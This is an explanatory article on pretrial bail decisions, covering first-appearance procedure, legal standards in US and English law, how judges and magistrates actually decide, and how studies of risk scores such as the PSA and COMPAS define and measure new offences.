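# Predicting new offences at the bail hearing: pretrial detention and algorithmic risk scores

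## The decision at first appearance

Pretrial detention means holding an arrested person in jail before trial. In the United States, a judge or a lesser judicial officer, such as a magistrate or court commissioner, usually decides whether to release the person within a day or two of the arrest, at a hearing called the first appearance. No court has yet found the person guilty of the charge, and the decision depends on a forecast of whether the person would come back to court and, in most places, whether they would commit a new offence in the meantime. Judges base this forecast on the charge, the criminal record and what the lawyers tell them. Dozens of American jurisdictions also give them a risk score, a number or category that ranks arrested people by their estimated chance of missing court or being arrested again. Most research on both kinds of forecast comes from the United States, and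 its findings depend on bail rules that differ between states.

### From booking to the order

Suppose police in Madison, Wisconsin, arrested a 26-year-old man named Daniel for burglary early on a Monday in 2018. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the actual procedure he would have faced in Dane County, which includes Madison. Greiner and colleagues wrote it while they were running a trial of a risk score there.

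Officers booked Daniel into the county jail before eight in the morning. If the charge had been a misdemeanour, he could have paid an amount set by a statewide schedule and gone home without seeing a judge. Because it was a felony, he had to appear before a court commissioner, and a local rule scheduled the hearing for Tuesday. Before the hearing, an assistant from the public defender's office tried to interview him in jail and filled in a single page on how long he had lived in the county, whether he had family there, and whether he had a job. The prosecutor's office put together a file with the charges, a police affidavit and a short note of earlier convictions and missed court dates. County staff looked up his record to calculate his Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk score based on age and criminal history. The commissioner received the score in only some cases.

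The hearing took place in the early afternoon, in a courtroom attached to the jail. The commissioner reread the charges and the affidavit on a desktop computer, then heard from the two lawyers. The prosecutor usually talked about the charge, the record and the facts in the affidavit. The defender pointed to anything favourable in the same material and added the defendant's job and family. Daniel would ordinarily not have addressed the court. If the prosecutor agreed to release, the commissioner ordinarily ordered it. Each case took three to seven minutes, and a session covered roughly 20 to 40 people. One lawyer from each office handled nearly every case, and sometimes opened the file for the first time at the hearing.

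Some defendants get even less of a hearing than this. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where judges made the first decision from paper files alone, while also checking whether the police had had probable cause for the arrest. Nobody spoke for either side. In an online system, the judge saw the charges, an affidavit of a paragraph or two (almost always from the arresting officer), any criminal history they chose to search for and, in some cases, the PSA. A Utah judge would have learned of Daniel's job and family only if the officer had mentioned them.

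The wait for a first appearance also varies and can be as little as a day, but *Why People Sit in Jail for Days Before Their First Bail Hearing*, by the advocacy group The Bail Project, describes counties where people can spend weeks in jail before they see a judge. Some places shorten the time in jail by letting jail or pretrial staff release eligible people before the first appearance. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* recommends combining this with risk scores. Hearings run longer when a prosecutor openly asks for detention. In Cook County, Illinois, after the state ended cash bail, such hearings averaged more than 22 minutes over three days of observation, and one lasted almost an hour, according to *Doing Without Cash Bail in Illinois*.

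### The orders open to the judge

American judges generally choose among four kinds of order. Release on recognizance frees the person on a promise to return to court, with no payment. Release on conditions adds duties such as a curfew, regular check-ins, drug treatment, or staying away from the alleged victim. Cash bail requires a deposit before the person is released. A detention order, also called remand, keeps the person in jail without the option of paying for release.

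The United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), the chapter that contains the Bail Reform Act of 1984, ranks these by preference for federal courts. The judge must start with recognizance or an unsecured bond, which is a promise to pay if the person fails to appear. If that is not enough, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that would be sufficient. Detention is the last option, for when no combination of conditions would reasonably assure the person's return and the safety of others.

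In Dane County, the commissioner had fewer options. The commissioner could impose a "signature bond", which named a sum the person would owe after missing court or breaking a condition, or a cash bond, which had to be paid up front. The county rarely tried to collect on signature bonds, so they worked much like release on recognizance. Wisconsin law also allowed detention without bond, but officials thought the process so burdensome that they treated it as unusable, and Greiner and colleagues had no record of anyone trying it. A county study they cite found that 72 percent of people arrested between 2012 and 2016 received only signature bonds, while about 19 percent of cases involved cash bail.

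### Flight and danger

The law also limits which risks a judge may act on. Under federal law, these are that the person will not return to court or will endanger someone. Under the United States Code, the judge must weigh the nature of the charge, the strength of the evidence, the person's history (family ties, work, money, drug use, criminal record and past court attendance) and the seriousness of the danger that release would pose.

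However, a federal prosecutor cannot ask for detention in every case. The charge must be on a list that includes crimes of violence, offences with a possible life sentence, major drug offences and felonies involving a firearm, or there must be a serious risk of flight, obstruction of justice or intimidation of witnesses. At the hearing, the defendant has a right to a lawyer and may testify, call witnesses and cross-examine opposing witnesses. Facts that support a finding of danger need "clear and convincing evidence", a standard stricter than more-likely-than-not and looser than proof beyond reasonable doubt. For some charges, including drug offences with a maximum sentence of ten years or more, the Code presumes that no release conditions will be enough unless the defendant produces something to rebut this. The Code gives no percentage for how likely a new offence must be to justify detention.

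In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court settled a dispute over whether danger to the public could justify pretrial detention. Prosecutors had described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family. A trial court ordered him and a co-defendant detained under the Bail Reform Act of 1984 because it found that no release conditions would protect the public. An appeals court then struck down that part of the Act, reasoning that criminal law holds people accountable for what they have done, not for what they might do. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The majority rejected the due process claim, holding that detention under the Act is regulation and not punishment because Congress meant it to prevent crime by people on release and confined it to serious charges, with a prompt hearing and limits on its length. It also held that nothing in the text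 of the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive bail restricts the government to preventing flight.

The holding is narrower than its reputation suggests. Salerno's lawyers argued that the Act was invalid on its face, which required them to show that it could not validly apply in any circumstances. The Court rejected only that argument and expressly left open when a long detention becomes punishment. It also relied on the Act's procedural safeguards. Salerno's own hearing included wiretap evidence, an offer of testimony from two trial witnesses, character witnesses for the defence and a letter from his doctor, while Daniel's lasted a few minutes. The moral and legal limits of jailing people for what they may do are a separate dispute.

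*Salerno* allows legislatures to make danger a ground for detention but does not require it, and New York has not done so. The current rule is section 510.10 of the state's criminal procedure law, *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied* (New York State Senate). The judge must decide whether the particular defendant "poses a risk of flight to avoid prosecution", choose an order that will reasonably assure a return to court, and explain the choice. For most charges the judge has to release the person, with non-monetary conditions if necessary. The judge can set bail only for offences on a "qualifying" list, and can order remand only for the felonies on that list. Legislators have loosened the 2019 version several times. In 2023 they removed the duty to use the "least restrictive" means, but the public radio station WSHU (2023) reported that the new wording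 still aimed at getting defendants back to court.

New York's highest court enforced the flight test in October 2025. A trial judge had sent a defendant back to jail after saying only that the court had considered the statutory factors. In *People ex rel. Kon v Lynelle Maginley-Liddie*, Judge Halligan (2025) held that this was an abuse of discretion because the trial judge had neither found a risk of flight nor given reasons. The script that the state's courts now recommend to judges, the New York State Unified Court System's *Reasons for a Securing Order*, has one option for finding that the defendant poses a risk of flight and another for finding that the defendant does not, but none for danger. Fanelli (2026), in *Bail reform remains major issue in NY governor's race*, noted that federal courts and nearly all states let judges consider danger and that New York still does not.

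The line between flight risk and the risk of new offences is less clear in practice than in the law. New York's list of factors includes any history of using or possessing a firearm, breaches of orders of protection, and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm. A judge may use these only as signs of flight risk, but anyone worried about violence would consider them too. For people already on release, a second charge of harming a person or property can also allow a judge to set bail when neither charge would have done so alone. This eligibility rule looks much like concern about reoffending. Wisconsin law, at the time of Daniel's arrest, separated the two grounds differently. A judge could set the amount of bail only to secure his appearance, but could impose other conditions to protect people from serious bodily harm.

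### Jail without a detention order

If the Dane County commissioner wanted Daniel held, the practical course was to set a high cash bond, knowing it might well keep him in jail until his case ended. The order would formally have allowed his release on payment. For someone who can't pay, such an order amounts to detention, and it comes without the findings that a federal detention order requires.

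In 2017 a judge set bail for the defendant in the New York case at $50,000 in cash or a $75,000 bond. He could not raise either, and he stayed in jail until his trial. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court later ordered a new trial, which raised the question of his release again. In federal court, the United States Code forbids a judge to set a money condition that leaves the person in jail before trial.

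A person may also stay in jail after the judge releases them on recognizance, because of an immigration hold or because the arrest broke the terms of release in another case. Imai and colleagues therefore use "release" for the judge's decision not to require cash, whatever happened to the person afterwards. Other researchers count who left jail. This difference in definition alone could lead two studies of the same courthouse to report different detention rates.

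On the last weekday of June 2024, local jails in the United States held 450,700 people who had not been convicted on their current charge, according to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026). They made up 68 percent of the jail population, up from 59 percent in 2014. Jails recorded 7.9 million admissions in the year to that June, and the average stay was 31 days for all inmates, convicted or not. The 450,700 include some people held for reasons other than a pending charge, and the figure does not separate those under a detention order from those who could not pay bail.

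### Right and wrong forecasts

Any forecast of this kind puts some people in the wrong group. Fanelli reports that, of the people New York courts released without bail between 2021 and 2025, 20 percent were rearrested on a new charge before their first case ended. As an example, suppose that 20 of 100 arrested people would be rearrested if a court released them all, and that either a judge or a score classes 30 of the 100 as high risk. The split between the rows below is invented.

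| | Rearrested if released | Not rearrested if released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as high risk | 10 | 20 (false positives) | 30 |
| Classed as low risk | 10 (false negatives) | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 20 percent. A false positive is a person classed as high risk who would not have the outcome if released, and a false negative is a person classed as low risk who has it. The forecast in the table is informative, since a third of the high-risk group would be rearrested compared with a seventh of the low-risk group, but two out of three people in the high-risk group are false positives.

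That proportion is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which statisticians calculate from the column rather than the row. The false positive rate is 25 percent, or 20 of the 80 people who would not have been arrested again. The false negative rate is 50 percent, or 10 of the 20 people who would have been.

A lower base rate makes false positives harder to avoid. Only about 2 percent of the people in New York's figures were rearrested for a violent felony. If a forecast of violence flagged 30 people out of 100, including the two who would be rearrested for a violent felony, the other 28 would be false positives.

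Suppose the court jails all 30 people in the high-risk row. Its records will show that 10 of the 70 people released were rearrested. They will show no new arrests for the 30 in jail, and nothing to distinguish the 10 who would have been rearrested from the 20 who would not. This gap is a central problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), because outcomes exist only for defendants whom judges released. The 20 percent above has the same weakness as a base rate, because it too describes only people whom judges chose to release.

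So a judge often learns when a released defendant commits a new offence, but hardly ever learns that a jailed defendant would not have committed one. In June 2025 a man who was free on bail in a drug case, and who had skipped his sentencing, killed someone in a robbery in Rochester, New York, and then shot at a police officer. By October 2026, Fanelli reported, cases like his had become a talking point in the race for governor. No reporter could write a matching story about a false positive, a person jailed who would not have offended, because nobody can identify one. Some jailed people are released later, when a judge reviews the bail or a relative finds the money, and their conduct after release goes into the records. Those records cannot show what they would have done during the weeks they spent in jail.

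## How judges decide without a score

### The prosecutor's request

A judge without a risk score must decide using only the file and a few minutes of argument. Ebbesen and Konecni studied which parts of this material San Diego judges use, once with invented cases and once in court (*Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, 1975).

Eighteen judges each read eight invented robbery files and wrote down the cash bail they would set. The researchers told them the files came from the court's archives. The files differed in whether the defendant had a felony record, how strong his ties to San Diego were, and what sums the prosecutor and the defence lawyer asked for. Local ties mattered most. A man with a job, family and several years in the city got lower bail than an unemployed newcomer. The prosecutor's request came second and the criminal record third, while the defence lawyer's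 figure made no detectable difference. When the prosecutor's request rose from about $1,600 to about $6,250, average bail rose only from $1,916 to $2,918.

Observers then found a different pattern in 106 real felony hearings before five of the same judges. With four murder cases excluded, the prosecutor's and defence lawyer's requests, the charge, the defendant's record and local ties together accounted for 94 percent of the variation in bail. The prosecutor's request was by far the strongest predictor. Once the researchers controlled for both lawyers' requests, the record and local ties added nothing measurable to the prediction. For most types of crime, prosecutors asked for more bail from people with strong local ties than from newcomers, though some of those comparisons rest on two or three cases.

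The courtroom data do not prove that the judges simply followed the prosecutors' requests. An experienced prosecutor may ask for what a familiar judge is likely to grant, and then the request would predict the bail without causing it. The invented cases avoid this problem because the researchers chose the requests independently of the other facts. The requests still affected bail, but much less than the courtroom figures alone would indicate. Five judges in one courthouse fifty years ago are also weak evidence for the whole country, although the commissioner in Dane County, too, ordinarily ordered release when the prosecutor agreed to it.

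Under English law, a court must reach its own conclusion on bail even if the prosecutor does not oppose it, according to *When “No Opposition to Bail” still results in a remand into custody*, a note by the law firm JMW on a 2025 High Court ruling.

### A rule with three questions

In England, "bail" means release itself, with or without conditions, and the alternative is a remand in custody. Magistrates make most of these decisions, and most magistrates are part-timers who are not professional lawyers. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, a doctoral thesis, observed them in two courts and tested which of several rules best predicted their decisions. For one of the courts, which the thesis calls court A, the best rule had three questions:

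1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions?
2. Did the previous court impose conditions or custody?
3. Did the police impose conditions or custody?

The rule goes through the questions in order until the answer to one is "yes", and then predicts a restrictive decision (conditional bail or custody). If every answer is "no" or unknown, it predicts unconditional bail.

Suppose Adam and Ben both appear in court A. Adam is charged with burglary, has earlier convictions and is out of work. The prosecutor neither opposes bail nor asks for conditions, the previous court released him unconditionally, and nobody mentions what the police decided. The answers are no, no and unknown, so the rule predicts unconditional bail. Ben is charged with minor theft and has a clean record, a full-time job and a home with his parents, but the prosecutor asks the court to order him to live at that address.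 The first answer is yes, so the rule predicts a restrictive decision without using the other two answers. A weighted checklist would count Ben's job and clean record against the prosecutor's request, but under this rule nothing can outweigh a yes. The rule also treats conditional bail and custody as the same outcome, so it doesn't predict whether Ben would go to jail.

The rule predicted 92 percent of court A's decisions in cases that Dhami had not used to build it, against 80 percent for a weighted checklist. In the other court, a similar rule that began with previous convictions predicted about 86 percent, against 73 percent for the checklist. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami described magistrates in the two courts as "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, and found no significant relation between those earlier decisions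 and the characteristics of the case. The magistrates sometimes had little else to use. In the court whose rule began with previous convictions, the observers found no information about such convictions in 136 of 183 cases.

The evidence on individual magistrates is weaker. Dhami also posted invented cases to magistrates around the country, and 81 completed them. On seven new cases each, the simple rule predicted 66 percent of their decisions, compared with about half for guessing. It was the best of three rules for only a third of the magistrates. For the rest, another rule did better or at least two tied. Even a rule that predicts decisions well may not describe how magistrates reason, since different reasoning can lead to the same decision.

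Magistrates' own accounts did not match the rules either. Dhami asked them to rank nine facts by importance and found almost no relation between their rankings and those in the fitted rules, with an average correlation of 0.09. For 61 magistrates the fitted rule used a single fact, and only 13 of them ranked that fact first. Ebbesen and Konecni (1985), in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, similarly concluded that officials making bail, sentencing and plea bargaining decisions follow different policies from the ones they believe they follow. However, the fitted rules were right only two times in three, so they are an unreliable standard for judging how well magistrates understand their own decisions.

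Magistrates' explanations in court do little to settle the matter. For *Remand Decision Making in the Magistrates Court* (2023), by the law reform group JUSTICE, observers watched 742 hearings. Only two in ten decisions to impose custody or conditions cited the relevant law and gave full reasons based on the facts, according to JUSTICE's summary, *Courts regularly not following the law when jailing people awaiting trial*. In a reply quoted in JUSTICE's *Improving remand decisions in the Magistrates’ Courts*, the Magistrates' Association calls remand hearings "among the most complex and pressured decisions made in court".

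### The same defendant before different judges

Which judge hears a case matters a great deal in New York City. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that the most lenient fifth of judges there had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Chance largely decides which judge hears a case, so the two groups should see similar defendants on average. At least about 25 of every 100 people arrested would therefore get a different result from a typical judge in one group than from a typical judge in the other. This suggests that judges do not all rely on the same few cues in the same way.

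Some of that spread may come from how judges treat New York's flight-risk test. New York Focus' *Death at Rikers* (2021) reported that judges had long cited flight risk when their real concern was public safety. A judge who weighs public safety may decide differently about the same defendant than one who follows the statute and considers only flight risk.

A later study covered more than 48,000 cases arraigned in the city between January 2020 and June 2022. Law360's *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate* reported that, after adjustment for 16 factors that might have affected the decision, defendants who appeared before 14 of the judges were substantially more likely to be detained. Statistical adjustment is a weaker safeguard than random assignment because it can correct only for recorded differences. Judges' careers may explain part of the variation. Kost (2026), in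 the local news site Gothamist, described research in which former prosecutors and police officers on the city's bench were more likely to detain people and set higher bail.

In Queens, the share of misdemeanour defendants released on recognizance fell from 86 percent in 2021 to 74 percent in 2024, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Bail rates rose steeply in Queens, report finds*. One of the researchers behind those figures took the variation within boroughs as a sign that decision-makers, including prosecutors and judges, influence outcomes.

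### Ranking, tolerance and inconsistency

Judges with similar cases can reach different results because one is better at telling risky people from safe ones, accepts more risk, or decides differently from day to day. These causes call for different remedies, and a release rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

This invented example again has 100 arrested people, 20 of whom would be rearrested if a court released them all. Judge Allen and Judge Baker rank the 100 identically by risk, but Baker tolerates more risk and jails only the ten people ranked riskiest. Judge Clark tolerates as much risk as Allen but ranks people no better than chance.

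| Judge | Jailed | Jailed who would have been rearrested | Released | Released who are rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 30 | 10 | 70 | 10 (14 percent) |
| Baker | 10 | 5 | 90 | 15 (17 percent) |
| Clark | 30 | 6 | 70 | 14 (20 percent) |

Court records would show everything in this table except how many of the jailed people would have been rearrested. Baker's released defendants have a higher rearrest rate than Allen's only because Baker released more people, not because Baker has poorer judgment. Allen and Clark release equal numbers, so the difference between their rearrest rates reflects skill, provided they drew similar cases.

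Suppose Judge Davis ranks people exactly as Allen does but jails 40 out of 100 on harsh days and 20 on lenient ones, which still averages 30. Davis jails the 35th riskiest person on a harsh day and releases the 25th riskiest on a lenient one. Over a year, Davis therefore jails a less risky mix of people than Allen and would look like a poorer judge of risk in the records.

The 25-point gap in New York mostly reflects how much risk judges accept or believe they see. A judge who overestimates everyone's risk will jail as many people as one who tolerates little risk. The gap is poor evidence of how well judges rank defendants by risk, which researchers have studied by comparing New York's judges with a statistical model. A more direct method is to have judges write down their forecasts. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study by Gottfredson in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, did this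 for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. The correlation between the forecasts and reoffending over the next 20 years was weak, at about 0.2. The judges were making sentencing decisions, though, and the sentences may have changed what people did. Twenty years is also far longer than a case stays pending.

The cleanest evidence of inconsistency comes from Dhami's postal study, which repeated seven cases with only the defendant's name changed. Dhami measured agreement between each magistrate's two sets of decisions with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.69. Of the 81 magistrates, 29 were perfectly consistent and 12 scored below 0.40, although seven pairs are few for judging any one person's consistency. Magistrates also often disagreed with each other, with 31 percent departing from the most common decision in an average case.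 In real courts nobody hears the same case twice, so researchers look for irrelevant events that shift decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it should have won. This evidence also comes from sentencing, and an effect of this size would explain little of the spread between New York's bail judges.

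### What judges learn and what they get blamed for

Practice improves forecasts when people find out how their forecasts turned out. Dhami notes that English magistrates had no formal system for finding out, and those who sat part-time would often be absent when someone they had released came back to court. Experienced magistrates were no more consistent than newer ones. Magistrates' confidence averaged 8.3 on a scale that ran to 10, and it was unrelated to their consistency.

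The news that reaches a judge is almost all about released defendants, so a mistaken belief about who is risky can last. Suppose a judge releases a man with a history of drug use, and he commits a robbery. The judge may then start jailing everyone with such a history, and so would no longer see the cases that could correct the belief.

Public blame also falls more heavily on release than on detention. In March 2025 Fox News reported a *New York Post* analysis of 96 city judges that singled out a Queens judge for releasing 29 of 34 people accused of violent felonies. The report also mentioned a notorious defendant whom the judge had once freed. The figure of 29 includes any releases after which nothing went wrong, and those were not mistakes. Judges who detain many defendants can also be singled out, as the study of fourteen New York judges shows.

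Fear of blame could change a judge's decisions without changing the judge's estimate of risk. A judge who regards one violent crime by a released person as no worse than one needless detention would detain only people whose risk of committing such a crime exceeded 50 percent. If fear of blame leads the judge to treat the crime as 19 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 5 percent. Counting releases does not test this argument about incentives. Judges also answer to appeal courts and to the law's preference for release, both of which encourage them to detain fewer people.

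### What the record leaves out

Judges can fairly say they learn things that no database holds. A victim may describe threats that never led to a charge, or a defence lawyer may have found a treatment place that opens the next morning. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish unrecorded facts of this kind, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, meaning cues that are striking but carry little or no information. They count demeanour as noise, along with the judge's own fatigue. That is a reasonable guess about demeanour, because it may reflect a lawyer's coaching or a night in a cell, and racial bias can affect how a judge reads it. But a cue is information only if it predicts new offences among people whose recorded facts are the same.

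Such cues could have had little further effect on bail in the San Diego hearings, since five recorded factors already accounted for 94 percent of the variation. But one of those factors was the prosecutor's request, and a victim's account may well have reached the judge through it.

A good way to test whether hearings improve judges' forecasts would be to have judges write down a percentage risk after reading the file and again after the hearing. Researchers could then follow the people released and check which forecast ranked them more accurately. Judges would often jail the people whose hearings went badly, which would leave them out of the results, so the test would work best with judges who release nearly everyone. Courts could also randomly assign some cases to a decision based on the file alone and others to a full hearing, then compare rearrests at equal release rates. Testing whether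 a place in a treatment programme indicates lower risk needs a different design, because the treatment itself may lower the risk. Researchers could separate the two effects only by offering places at random.

Studies of giving courts extra information mostly measure whether it changes decisions. English bail information schemes check a defendant's community ties and pass the results to the court. Early evaluations found that the schemes kept some people out of custody. When Dhami tested the schemes with invented cases, the information made magistrates more confident but did not change their decisions.

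## What counts as a new crime

To check a judge's forecast or a risk score, researchers need a recorded event to compare it with. The new-crime outcome is the event that a study or score counts as a new offence. Nobody can record every offence that released people commit, so researchers use police or court records, most often of a new arrest. They must also decide how serious the offence has to be, how long to follow each person, and how to treat time spent in jail. These choices can make the measured crime rate of the same group several times higher or lower.

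### Definitions in use

*Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), a document on the Utah courts' website, gives the official definitions for the PSA. A new crime is an arrest for a criminal or traffic offence that can carry jail or prison, allegedly committed while the person was on release and the case was still pending. The violent-crime scale covers offences in which someone causes or attempts physical injury, such as robbery, kidnapping, rape and assaults that hurt someone, but not threats or harassment. The document leaves a blank for each state's own list of violent offences, so what counts as a violent crime can differ somewhat between states.

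The name of the new-crime scale has changed. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), a fact sheet from the charity that paid for the tool, described factors that predict whether a defendant "will commit new criminal activity". The current guide, APPR's *How the PSA Works*, calls the outcome "new criminal arrest" and counts citations and summonses, which order a person to court without taking them to jail. The newer name is less misleading, because a judge could easily read "activity" as a forecast of crime itself rather than of arrest.

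COMPAS is a commercial risk score that Broward County, Florida, has used in pretrial decisions. According to its maker's guide, the score would predict "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". ProPublica's reporters tested it but could not observe offences, so they looked for new crimes that led to a jail booking, as *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances, arrests for missing court, and charges for crimes committed before the person was scored.

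The table compares these definitions with those in the Utah and Dane County trials of the PSA.

| Definition | Event | Seriousness | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, 2018 wording | Arrest | Can carry jail or prison | Alleged offence falls between release and the end of the case |
| Dane County trial, interim report | Arrest, booking or citation | Can carry jail or prison | Arrest or citation falls between first appearance and the end of the case |
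| Utah trial | Arrest or citation | Can carry jail or prison | Two years from random assignment |
| COMPAS, maker's guide | New offence | Misdemeanour or felony | Two years from the score |
| COMPAS, ProPublica's test | Arrest with a jail booking | Excludes traffic tickets and some local offences | Two years, leaving out time in jail or prison |

Even the two pretrial windows differ. Suppose a court releases a man in March, and in June the police arrest him for a burglary he allegedly committed in January. Greiner and colleagues dated new crimes by arrest, so the burglary would count as a new crime in their Dane County study, but it would not count under the PSA's wording because it allegedly happened before his release.

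### One group, several crime rates

Suppose courts release 1,000 people immediately after their first appearance and every case stays open for 11 months. All the figures below are invented.

| What counts as a new crime | People out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Arrest or citation for an offence that can carry jail, while the case is open | 200 |
| The same, but only if prosecutors file a charge | 160 |
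| The same, but only if the charge ends in a conviction | 100 |
| Arrest for a violent offence, while the case is open | 40 |
| Arrest or citation for an offence that can carry jail, within two years | 385 |
| Arrest with a jail booking, within two years | 290 |

A newspaper could truthfully report a crime rate of 4 percent or 38.5 percent for these people. Who counts as having committed a new crime also depends on the definition. Police cite Erin in month three for driving on a suspended licence, which can carry a jail sentence in her state, and she pleads guilty. Officers book Frank into jail for shoplifting in month five, and the prosecutor later drops the charge. Gina's first new arrest, for assault, comes in month 18, seven months after her original case ended. The Utah definition includes all three. The PSA's current definition includes Erin and Frank, ProPublica's includes Frank and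 Gina, and a count of convictions during the open case includes only Erin.

All these rows count people, not arrests. The 200 people in the first row might have 290 arrests. Greiner and colleagues analysed their Dane County outcomes both ways. The number of people with any arrest indicates how many others were not arrested, while the number of arrests is closer to a measure of the total burden on the public.

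Measured rates of new crime vary widely depending on which charges are counted. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organisation, examined New York cases from 2020 onwards, when the pandemic was disrupting the courts. Of the people released under supervision, 36 percent were rearrested on some charge, 14 percent on a nonviolent felony charge and 4.7 percent on a violent felony charge.

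In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the definition of a violent crime was publicly disputed. After the chief judge changed the county's bail practices in September 2017, his office reported that 99.4 percent of the 24,504 people released in the next 15 months had no new arrest for a violent crime. When the *Chicago Tribune* also counted domestic violence, battery and simple assault, the figure fell to 97.6 percent. The share with a violent arrest was small under either definition, but it quadrupled from 0.6 to 2.4 percent, or from about 150 people to about 590. The *Cook County Bail Report* calls the difference of 1.8 points statistically and substantively insignificant, but statistical significance is not relevant here because both figures describe the same people.

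According to ABA Journal's *Number of crimes committed by released arrestees jumped after Chicago-area bail reform*, the chief judge's review also covered only people originally charged with felonies, and counted only the first new charge against each. Someone charged after release with shoplifting and later with murder would be counted only for the shoplifting.

### Time in which to be arrested

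A person can be arrested again only while free, and researchers call that time exposure. Suppose that each month, any of the 1,000 people who has not yet had a new arrest or citation has a 2 percent chance of one. The chance of at least one in *t* months is then 1 − 0.98<sup>*t*</sup>, or about 20 percent over 11 months, which gives the 200 people in the table. If the court finished every case in six months, the figure would be about 11 percent. A court that took 11 months would therefore appear to release more dangerous people than one that took six, even if the people were the same.

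Early release has a similar effect. A second hypothetical county has the same defendants and the same 11-month cases, but everyone there waits five months in jail until a relative finds the bail money. They are then free for six months, and about 11 percent are arrested before their cases end. If that county starts releasing people at once, its recorded crime rate will rise to 20 percent even though people behave no differently when free. The extra arrests are real and matter to the public, but they are not evidence that judges have become worse at choosing whom to release. Counting arrests per month at liberty separates the effect of longer release from the effect of worse choices, because that rate stays at 2 percent when only the time at liberty changes.

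The adjustment matters most for the few people who spend a long time in jail. In Dane County the median time in jail before the case ended was 10 days, the average was 54 and the maximum was 568. For Utah, Imai and colleagues defined new crime so that it could not occur in jail. Among defendants whom the PSA system recommended for release and whose judge did not receive the score, 9.8 percent of those released without cash bail had a new arrest or citation, compared with 14.0 percent of those given cash bail. Some people in the cash bail group spent less time free, so comparing rates per month free would probably widen the gap.

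A fixed two-year window avoids the problem of slow and fast courts, but it also counts arrests made after the pretrial period. In the invented group, 185 of the 385 people had their first new arrest after the original case had closed. A detention order at first appearance could not have kept them in jail at that point, because the order ends with the case. A judge who reads a two-year risk of 38.5 percent as the risk during the case would nearly double the true figure. Greiner and colleagues planned a two-year window for their final report, at the request of the PSA's funder. The longer window has an advantage in a trial of this kind, because showing judges the score might change how long cases take.

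The choice of window can also change what a study finds about a policy. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a New York research centre, examined the state's bail reform over a pretrial period capped at six months and again over two years. Re-arrests rose in the short period among people who already had another case pending, but the rise had disappeared at two years, according to Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Did Not Increase Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025). Both findings can be true, because release may bring forward some arrests that would otherwise have come later. The centre's earlier report on the suburbs and upstate counties (Data Collaborative for Justice, 2024) also followed everyone for at least two years, well past the end of most cases.

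Follow-up also has to be equally long for the people being compared. Loyola University Chicago's *Dollars and Sense in Cook County* reports that critics faulted the chief judge's review for cutting short the follow-up of people released after bail reform and for ignoring seasonal differences between the two groups. Cassell and Fowles were among the critics who reanalysed the review, in *Does Bail Reform Increase Crime?* (2020). The Loyola researchers then made their own comparison, which the MacArthur Foundation summarises in *Cook County bail reform had no effect on new criminal activity*. Both before and after the reform, prosecutors filed a new case against 17 percent of released defendants and a new violent case against 3 percent.

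ProPublica made a different error with its follow-up window. Its records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the reporters dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. This raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. It didn't change the false positive rate, because the extra people all had a new arrest. Many researchers later used the same data.

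### From offence to arrest

Most offences never lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey estimates that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the American police in 2019. If police made an arrest in half of reported assaults, one assault in five would lead to an arrest. A released person who committed one assault would then have an 80 percent chance of being counted in a study as having committed no crime. Someone who committed ten would have an 89 percent chance of at least one arrest, if each assault carried the same independent risk. Measuring only whether someone was arrested therefore identifies frequent offenders more reliably than occasional ones, though Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that the most frequent offenders run a lower risk of arrest per crime.

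In their own study, they asked whether police are equally likely to arrest Black and white people who commit violent crimes. They used police records of about 3.5 million incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender. The records include the offender's race even when police made no arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
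|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offence, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but Memphis accounted for about half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures. Within the 16 states, the gap for simple assault averaged 6 percentage points, compared with 13 when the researchers pooled all the incidents.

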